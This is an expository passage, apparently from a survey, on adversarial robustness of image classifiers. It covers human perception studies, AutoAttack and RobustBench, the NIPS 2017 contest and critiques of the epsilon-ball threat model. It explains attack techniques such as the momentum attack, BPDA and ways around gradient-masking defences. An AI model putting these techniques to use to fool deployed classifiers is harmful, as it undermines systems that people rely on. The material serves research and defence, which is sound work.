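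### Misleading people

A person can also give the wrong answer while the original label is still right. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an ε of 32 levels. To make the perturbations more likely to affect people, the researchers attacked ten networks at once and blurred each network's input the way the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze.

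Participants made more mistakes on pictures with the attack's perturbation than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped noise is equally strong but no longer lines up with the picture, so poor image quality can't explain the difference. The effect varied between people. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the flipped control. In another test, with a perturbation size of 40 levels, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time.

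Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class, so the attack misled hurried viewers without changing the correct label. They add that research on viewers without a time limit will need a better standard for the correct label than human perception. If people's considered judgement defines the label, an attack that changes this judgement also changes the label, so people who give the new label are not mistaken.

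This problem makes the results of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, harder to interpret. They showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers did not match the original category. When those perturbations targeted a specific category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

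Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as disruptions of human perception. But the effect was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that many of the pictures really had come to look like another animal. The study didn't test unlimited viewing, so it doesn't show how many did.

The experiment's L2 budget of 30 is also much larger than the standard L∞ budgets allow. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by about 20/255. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 12.2. The experiment still shows that the choice of network matters, but not that standard ImageNet budgets change labels this often. Attacks on robust networks are more likely to produce recognisable features of another class, so invalid images may become more common as defences improve.

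### Categories outside the ball

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained to resist such attacks also divide images into classes as people do. They used four ImageNet networks trained to resist perturbations of 4/255. From the output of an image generator, they collected 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For instance, one network might label a picture "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, giving ten judgements per picture.

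Each picture was designed to make two of the four networks give opposite answers, and they always did. On these pictures, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because exactly one network in each pair matched each person's answer. One network could still have agreed with people far more often than the others, but none did.

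Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues selected pictures on which robust networks disagree. They found no significant correlation between the 17 networks' accuracy under PGD and their agreement with people.

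The search didn't keep the pictures within 4/255 of any photograph, so these disagreements don't contradict the networks' measured robustness. Adversarial training penalises errors only in small neighbourhoods of the training images. It doesn't directly constrain where the network places class boundaries elsewhere.

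## How the epsilon ball shaped robustness benchmarks

Robustness inside the epsilon ball is only a small part of how a classifier behaves, but a program can measure it automatically. For CIFAR-10, the program compares 10,000 altered test images with the originals, about 31 million pixel values in all. It rejects any image with a pixel value changed by more than 8/255 and counts the correct labels to produce a single percentage. Research groups can compare their percentages if they use the same images, the same ε and equally strong attacks. The field took about six years to standardise all three.

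### Shared attack code

Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates under FGSM in 2014 and set ε separately for each experiment. Other researchers then had to write their own version of the attack, and a mistake in the code could make a defence look strong. To prevent this, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) released CleverHans, a free library of standard attacks. Their *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, in its 2018 revision, describes eleven attacks, including L-BFGS, FGSM, BIM and PGD. (The formula it prints for FGSM leaves out the sign function, which would make it a different attack. This is a fair argument for sharing code as well as formulas.)

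Papernot and colleagues also asked researchers to report the library's version number, the attacks they used and every setting. If a bug fix changed any benchmark result, the library's main version number would go up, so readers would know not to compare results from before and after the fix.

Papernot and colleagues give a sample sentence for papers that reports a test accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.3 and mentions no stronger attack. They write that researchers who use the library can be assured that high accuracy means a robust model, but this is true only if the attack is strong as well as correctly implemented. One-step training had already produced networks with high accuracy under a correctly implemented FGSM and almost none under PGD.

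### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their networks, first in the *MNIST challenge* (2017) at ε = 0.3 and then in the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) at 8/255. They published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret, releasing only a digest of each weights file, a short code that would expose any later change. Entrants emailed an altered copy of the whole test set, and a program checked that no pixel had changed by more than ε and then measured the network's accuracy on it. A few months later Mądry and colleagues released the weights and opened a second ranking for white-box attacks.

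| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best black-box attack | 92.8% | 63.4% |
| White-box FGSM | 96.4% | 55.6% |
| White-box PGD, one run | 92.5% | 47.0% |
| White-box PGD with restarts | 89.6% | 45.2% |
| Best white-box attack listed | 88.0% | 44.7% |

(PGD took 100 steps on MNIST, with 50 restarts in the fourth row, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10, with 10 restarts. The CIFAR-10 results run only to August 2018.)

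On MNIST, the best attack without access to the weights (black-box) lowered accuracy more than FGSM did with access (white-box), which suggests that FGSM was a poor test of this network. On CIFAR-10, white-box FGSM lowered accuracy more than any black-box attack, as expected, but it still left accuracy about 11 points higher than the best attack did.

Between November 2017 and August 2021, entrants lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 89.6% to 88.0%. So small a drop is unusually good evidence for a defence, because many entrants had designed new attacks and had a strong incentive to find a larger one. It also fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD. The evidence applies only to attacks inside the L∞ ball, and Sharma and Chen's L1-based attack had fooled a network from the same group on almost every digit.

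The two networks became standard targets for new attacks, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become specialised to them. On the CIFAR-10 ranking they looked at, the best attack beat the second-best by 0.03 percentage points.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The challenges tested one defence from one group. Google Brain organised a larger contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran them against each other. Kurakin and colleagues argue that this is closer to real security testing than when researchers evaluate their own defence, because both sides want to win.

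The organisers collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's classes. They gave entrants 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. They drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 for each batch of 100 images and gave the value to each attack, which had up to 500 seconds per batch. The organisers' software then moved every altered image back into the ball, so no attack could gain by exceeding the limit. The attackers didn't know the defences and couldn't query them.

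The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The score of a defence d was its average accuracy,

score(d) = 1/(|A|·N) × the number of pairs (a, k) for which d labels a(Iₖ) correctly,

where A is the set of attacks that ran without failing, |A| is their number, N is the number of images and a(Iₖ) is attack a's version of image k. The published raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most.

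| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Averaging accuracy across attacks lets a defence score well by surviving weak ones. If nine attacks leave its accuracy at 99% and a tenth leaves it at 9%, the average is 90%. The 65 targeted entries made this worse, since a targeted attack aims for one label and is usually poor at causing errors in general. If defences had been ranked by their accuracy under the worst attack, the one in 24th place would have come first.

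The baseline was an adversarially trained network from Tramèr and colleagues' work. Its worst-case score was probably low because attackers could obtain a copy and attack it directly. The winning untargeted attack did use such a network.

### A momentum attack and a denoiser

A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack was a version of BIM designed to transfer better. FGSM examples had transferred better than BIM examples between ordinary ImageNet networks, and the team's explanation was that one step fits the source network too loosely, while many steps fit it too closely. The attack therefore keeps a running sum of past gradients and takes its signs from the sum:

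gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₜ/‖∇ₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁), clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

Here ∇ₜ is the loss gradient at the current image, the running sum g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of g to keep at each step. The team used μ = 1 and ten steps of α = ε/10, so the image cannot leave the ball. With a single step, the attack is the same as FGSM.

Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient entries in three successive steps are +3, −1 and −1, in some small unit. BIM would brighten the pixel once and then darken it twice. The momentum attack follows the sign of the running sum, which is +3, +2 and then +1, so it would brighten the pixel all three times. Brief changes in the gradient, which may be specific to one network, therefore affect the result less.

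The team also attacked eight networks at once by averaging their scores. This combined attack fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The targeted version succeeded 40.2% of the time, although targeted examples had not transferred in the team's own tests. Many defences may have contained the same public networks that the team attacked.

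TSAIL's winning defence tried to remove the perturbation before classification. The team altered 20,000 ImageNet training images with FGSM and BIM and trained a network to predict the noise, which the defence then subtracts. Comparing pixels would be the obvious way to train such a denoiser, but the team compared a classifier's internal response to the cleaned image x̂ with its response to the original:

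‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where f_l is the output of layer l. A denoiser trained this way learns to remove the noise that affects the classifier most, even if some harmless noise remains.

Kurakin and colleagues point out that defences of this kind had failed when the attacker knew about them. The competition rules excluded such an attacker, so TSAIL achieved its 95.3% under a much easier threat model than the white-box one that later benchmarks adopted.

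### How defences lost their reported robustness

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues found it hard to tell which defences worked. Researchers had repeatedly used adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, to reduce a defence's robust accuracy far below the published figure. Better adaptive attacks even broke some defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

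Most of these failures were forms of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues describe three designs that stop standard attacks and rarely make a network more robust:

- **Zero gradients.** A defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can use the real rounding in the forward pass and pretend in the backward pass that it left the pixels unchanged. This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
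- **Randomness.** If the network resizes or shifts each image at random before classifying it, one gradient describes only one random draw. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws.
- **Optimisation while classifying.** Some defences search for a cleaner version of an image before they label it. To get an exact gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through the whole search, which takes a great deal of memory and time. Attackers usually need a loss designed for the particular defence.

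Croce and colleagues cite 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for both BPDA and the averaging method.

Large scores can also mask a network's gradients. If a two-class network scores the correct class 2 points above the wrong one, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 88%. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all the predictions the same, but the lead grows to 200 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes exactly zero. FGSM then returns the original image, although the boundary between the classes has not moved.

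RobustBench still lists defences that attacks have broken, including four from 2019 and 2020 with a robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences. Another defence, from 2020, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can activate a different set of units and make the loss jump. The paper that introduced it reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and a black-box attack with 30 restarts helped to reduce it to 7.4%.

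### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, and nobody can standardise them. An earlier website, RobustML, relied on volunteers to test published defences, but according to Croce and colleagues they didn't do so often enough. AutoAttack, which Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, instead runs four fixed attacks that need no tuning:

1. Automatic PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It adjusts its own step size, so a badly chosen step can't make a defence look robust.
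2. Automatic PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the closest image with a different label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients, so masking them has no effect on it.

The loss in the second attack deals with the problem of large scores. For an image with correct class y it is

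−(z_y − the highest score among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 still gives −0.5, so the gradient no longer disappears. The loss becomes positive when the network makes an error.

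AutoAttack runs its attacks in order, trying each one only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. It therefore scores the worst case for each image, whereas the NIPS competition averaged over attacks.

AutoAttack can also warn that the robust accuracy it reports may be too high. Square Attack runs after three white-box attacks and should find few adversarial examples that they missed. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, AutoAttack suggests trying an adaptive attack.

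### RobustBench's entry rules

Croce and colleagues limited RobustBench to defences that AutoAttack can test properly. A network must have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation while classifying. Entrants also need a public paper and must share their trained network, which the organisers test themselves. The perturbation budgets are fixed and are the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The leaderboard has a footnote for each network trained with an ε of 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

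These rules would have excluded the runner-up of the NIPS defence track, which relied on randomness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking and say they will drop them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded designs. They argue that a ranking without them would soon fill up with defences whose results nobody could trust, and the record of the preceding years supports this.

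AutoAttack can still overstate robustness within these rules, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy under any known attack. The largest correction near the top of the CIFAR-10 list is for a network built on differential equations. It scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network it was based on helped lower that to 64.2%.

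MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in the internal activations, which also flattens the gradients. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for three networks that RobustBench lists both with and without MeanSparse.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
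| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The adaptive attack combines automatic PGD with BPDA. In all three cases it removes the whole improvement and leaves the network slightly less robust than it was originally. AutoAttack gave no warning for any of them, so an unflagged result can still be about two or three points too high, more than the usual gap between neighbouring entries at the top of the benchmark.

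### Scores on CIFAR-10

RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks for the L∞ ball in April 2026. The best had a robust accuracy of 73.7%, up from 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

| Year | Main ingredient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.9% | 53.1% |
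| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger networks and extra data | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement since 2019 has come with more data and larger networks. Training still uses a variant of Mądry and colleagues' objective, with FGSM's sign step repeated inside it.

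A later network would rank first if RobustBench included it. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack. They present the AutoAttack result as a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but their comparison is with a 2023 network. The gain over the 2024 leader is about 1.3 points.

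Their experiments also show how much robustness depends on training data. A smaller transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 images reached 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the same architecture reached 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Scores this high are perhaps 15 points below the ceiling of roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people.

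### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, which hides how much accuracy they give up on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 defended networks in four of RobustBench's rankings with that of two undefended networks, one with the same or a closely related architecture and the other the best of any kind.

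| Ranking | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below a matched network | Points below the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

(Some of the paper's figure captions give ranges that conflict with these numbers, which come from its text and tables.)

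For many architectures, nobody has published an undefended result, so Bunzel had to use one from a related architecture. Only 41 of the 96 matches in the first row are exact, but those alone give a similar gap of 7.9 points. The CIFAR-100 gap is less certain, because the ten exact matches give 14.0 points instead of 17.5.

The averages include weak early networks and a few special cases, such as a small network with mathematically guaranteed robustness but only 44.7% accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% on unaltered images, 5.9 points below the best undefended network at 99.5%. But many of the leading robust networks were trained on tens of millions of synthetic images that the undefended networks did not have. A comparison with equal data might show a larger drop in accuracy.

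In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, because the ranking uses AutoAttack results. The network's robust accuracy under the adaptive attack is 73.10%, which would place it second.

### ImageNet at 4/255

The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. It also uses MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might lower its accuracy further.

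Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already gone well past that in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a billion-parameter Vision Transformer on more than a billion captioned web images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses. They trained it only against L∞ perturbations, but its accuracy under L2 and L1 attacks was also about 13 to 14 points higher than that of the best earlier L∞-trained networks.

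A one-step attack made training on this scale feasible. Wang and colleagues trained mostly on 112 × 112 pixel images with a single gradient step, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with three steps. In a test on a smaller network, using three steps from the beginning doubled the computation for the first stage and left accuracy under 20-step PGD unchanged at 52.5%. Using one step in the final stage lowered that accuracy to 50.6%. One-step training suits a small perturbation budget such as 4/255, and here the three-step final stage could also undo some of the damage from the one-step stage.

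### What a fixed ε did to research

A fixed budget let researchers build on each other's results. Pan, writing in November 2026, followed an existing protocol with AutoAttack at 8/255 and reran none of the competing methods. The new method beat the best published one-step method by 0.46 percentage points, and its results varied by about 0.2 between runs. Nobody could have detected such a small improvement in 2016, when using a different attack program might have changed the result by more.

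Papers keep using RobustBench's settings, even though the newest network in the RobustBench data that Bunzel used dates from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under FGSM, PGD at two step counts, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. It still includes FGSM twelve years after the attack was introduced, although FGSM adds little once the others have run.

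The main drawback of testing at a single ε is that researchers optimize for that ε. Suppose one network has a robust accuracy of 80% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, while another has 70% and 45%. A leaderboard that tests at 8/255 ranks the second network higher, although someone concerned with smaller perturbations would prefer the first. A plot of accuracy against ε would show both results, but it would require more computation and make ranking less convenient. Training at exactly the tested ε also encourages robustness only up to that ε, as with the MNIST networks that fail just above 0.3.

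A single average also leaves out differences that matter in use. Croce and colleagues found that robustness in their collection of networks varied greatly between classes, and that pictures of deer were especially easy to attack under L∞. Most of the L∞-robust networks were underconfident. Before correction, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. They were also worse at recognising that an image belonged to none of the known classes. However, networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures.

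AutoAttack at 8/255 is too strong to be of much use for comparing undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of almost every such network to below 10%, so it used a milder test. Its main conclusions about architectures and training methods were nearly the same under both tests.

*Beyond Accuracy* also repeats two objections that Lorenz and colleagues raised in 2021, when they asked whether RobustBench and AutoAttack were a suitable benchmark. They argued that AutoAttack changes images enough for a detector to pick them out easily, and that its results depend on image resolution. The resolution objection is hard to dispute, because the distance to a corner of the ball grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed.

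The detection argument is weaker than it looks. AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, so catching its unmodified images is an easy test, much like surviving FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the detector can design an image to fool both it and the classifier. The argument is still a valid objection to treating the AutoAttack score as the risk to a complete system, where an attacker may have to get past a detector and may not know how it works.

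A more radical change would be to drop the worst case. PRBench, a benchmark from 2025, is about probabilistic robustness, which asks how often a random perturbation causes an error:

the probability that the classifier labels x + δ correctly, for δ drawn at random from the ball.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same image. In the earlier example with 784 inputs, the sign attack changed the label, but random noise of the same size almost never would. That image counts as a failure in RobustBench but has a probabilistic robustness of nearly 100%.

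Probabilistic robustness is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on finding the strongest attack. If 1,000 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, the true error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for someone worried about sensor noise, if the noise resembles the random perturbations. It gives almost no assurance against an attacker with access to gradients, who needs only one adversarial example and can search for it directly.

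## Does the epsilon ball describe a real attacker?

Robustness benchmarks score a network against an attacker who receives a random photograph, knows the network's weights and may change any pixel value by up to ε. In 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that nobody had found a real attacker in this position. Goodfellow had helped to introduce the epsilon ball four years earlier. The group criticised only papers that presented their defences as security measures, and did not object to studying small perturbations for other reasons.

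Their argument has three premises:

1. A defence improves security only if it stops an attack that someone might plausibly carry out.
2. Real attackers seldom have to start from a given image, or to make changes that nobody notices.
3. Even for an attacker who does, an Lp norm (the family that includes L1, L2 and L∞) is a poor measure of what people notice.

They conclude that, unless researchers know what attackers want and can do, more robustness has no clear relationship to security.

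### Five kinds of permitted input

To support the second premise, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Must start from a given input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a change that nobody can detect | Yes | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: any change that leaves the content intact | Yes | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
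| Non-suspicious input: anything that seems real to a person | No | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and security guards |
| Content-constrained input: anything with a certain content or function | No | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The epsilon ball comes closest to the first row of the table, the only row without a convincing example. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed off a television screen, so the pirate gains nothing from keeping every pixel within eight brightness levels of the original. Spammers who send advertisements as pictures often make them from scratch, so there is no original to measure ε from.

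Papers on defences often used the example of a road sign subtly altered to mislead a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so car designers already have to plan for missing ones.

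They find similar problems with other popular examples. A driver who alters a licence plate to confuse a traffic camera may only trigger a human review, so a spray that overexposes the photograph would work better. A forged cheque that fools only the bank's software will fail when a teller looks at it.

The comparison with a fallen sign is most convincing if the attacker wants one crash at one junction. Passers-by can report a fallen sign, but a subtly altered one might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can make an attack easier to deny and harder to discover. An advertiser trying to evade an ad blocker also has a reason to keep changes small, because the ad still has to look good.

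These attackers prefer small changes but don't need them. If a small change fails, they can try a larger one or start from a different picture. A defence that works only inside the ball would make their attacks somewhat easier to notice, but it wouldn't stop them.

### The test set attack

An attacker who receives random images can simply submit them unaltered until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. If the classifier's clean accuracy is a, then k random images produce at least one error with probability

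1 − aᵏ.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so an attacker who submits ten unmodified images has a 74% chance (1 − 0.873¹⁰) of getting at least one misclassified. Adversarial training made this attack easier, since the chance is only 40% against an undefended network with 95% clean accuracy.

People without expertise already do something similar. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The pictures that fooled it included a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

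Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what the test set attack implies, and the paper presents his view separately. He argues that security depends little on the share of inputs a network gets wrong and more on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, a random image has zero probability of being an FGSM image, yet most undefended networks misclassify FGSM images.

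Earlier work by Gilmer and others supports Goodfellow's point. On an artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a network whose test error was below 10⁻⁸. The test set attack would need to try more than 100 million images on average to find an error.

Goodfellow proposes choosing a network according to how often attackers are likely to appear. If they send a share p of the images, overall accuracy is

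(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Suppose the undefended network has no robust accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' network has 45.8%. The two are equally accurate overall when p is about 14%, and the defended network is more accurate when p is higher. For a different defended network, the paper reports a threshold of 7.1%, based on a ten-step attack that may have overstated the network's robustness. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If one successful attack does as much damage as a thousand ordinary mistakes, the defence may be worth having even when attackers are rare.

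### What failure inside the ball implies

A model that fails under tight restrictions on the attacker also fails under looser ones. If a set B of permitted images contains the ball A, then

robust accuracy over B ≤ robust accuracy over A,

because an attacker with access to B can use every image in A. A network with 50% robust accuracy in the ball therefore has at most 50% against someone who may make any content-preserving change, provided that the ball itself preserves the content.

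Carlini and colleagues accept that the epsilon ball is highly limited and does not match real threats well, but they defend it because a model that lacks robustness in the ball will "almost certainly" lack it in more realistic settings. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, similarly call robustness in the ball a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical.

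Failure inside the epsilon ball predicts failure against a real attacker only if that attacker can submit any image in the ball. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't set each pixel value in a car's camera. An attacker without the model's weights may also never find the perturbation that a white-box attack finds. As Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, the threat model excludes changes that real attackers can make, yet assumes complete control over the input. Failure in the ball is therefore most worrying for a system that accepts uploaded files and uses a model whose weights are public.

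A network that withstands attacks within the epsilon ball can still fail against simple changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by changing only background pixels, those more than two steps away from any bright pixel of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without access to the weights or the training data.

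### The norm as a measure of similarity

The most direct evidence concerns the third premise. People barely notice when an image is shifted by one pixel, though the change is huge in any Lp norm, and they notice some perturbations far more often than others with the same ε. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem, because a larger ball contains more of the changes that people overlook but also more that they notice at once.

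Mangal and colleagues reply that no formal definition captures similarity of meaning between images. A second neural network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks. Proving that no permitted change will alter the label requires an exact description of the permitted changes, and a norm provides one.

Norms can also describe some changes that alter pixel values a lot, such as rotation. Researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixel changes and use much of the same mathematics. This is a good reason to study norms, but it does not make the L∞ ball a better description of what people see or what attackers do.

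### A test problem without a security claim

Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons to study the ball, which apply even for researchers who accept all three premises. The first is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. The second is to measure how far machines are from human abilities, since small perturbations can defeat networks that classify ordinary photographs as well as people do.

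According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper's authors intended the epsilon ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution to it would also work on other problems. By 2018, the best defences trained on the attack used in the benchmark and seemed not to resist other kinds. Evaluation had not been easy either, since later work had shown that 18 defences were weaker than reported. Goodfellow says in a separate footnote that research on small perturbations is useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and that it may help security later.

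The case for the toy problem therefore depends on whether progress inside the ball carries over to other changes, which researchers can measure.

### Robustness across norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks against one kind of perturbation and tested them against others. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2 on MNIST, and to 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack on it fails.

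| Network | Clean | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, trained on all three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
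| CIFAR-10, trained on both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

On MNIST, L∞ training barely improved robustness to L1 and L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it helped a little against L1, while L1 training gave much more protection against L∞. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image lowered accuracy by only four to five points on each CIFAR-10 test, but by about 20 points on the L∞ test for MNIST.

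Gradient attacks underestimated how vulnerable the L∞-trained MNIST network was to L2 perturbations. Its accuracy was 78.1% under L2 PGD but 14.0% under an attack that used only the network's outputs. The network's threshold filters have zero gradient at dark pixels, so the gradient doesn't indicate which background pixels PGD should brighten.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image has one strong pixel, which usually equals the label, and many weak pixels. If there are 10,000 weak pixels, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum then matches the label 99.9% of the time.

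An L1 budget of 2 is enough to reverse the strong pixel, but it can change the sum of the weak pixels by at most 2. An L∞ budget of 0.06 hardly affects the strong pixel, but it can shift every weak pixel by 0.06, so that together they look exactly like those of the other class.

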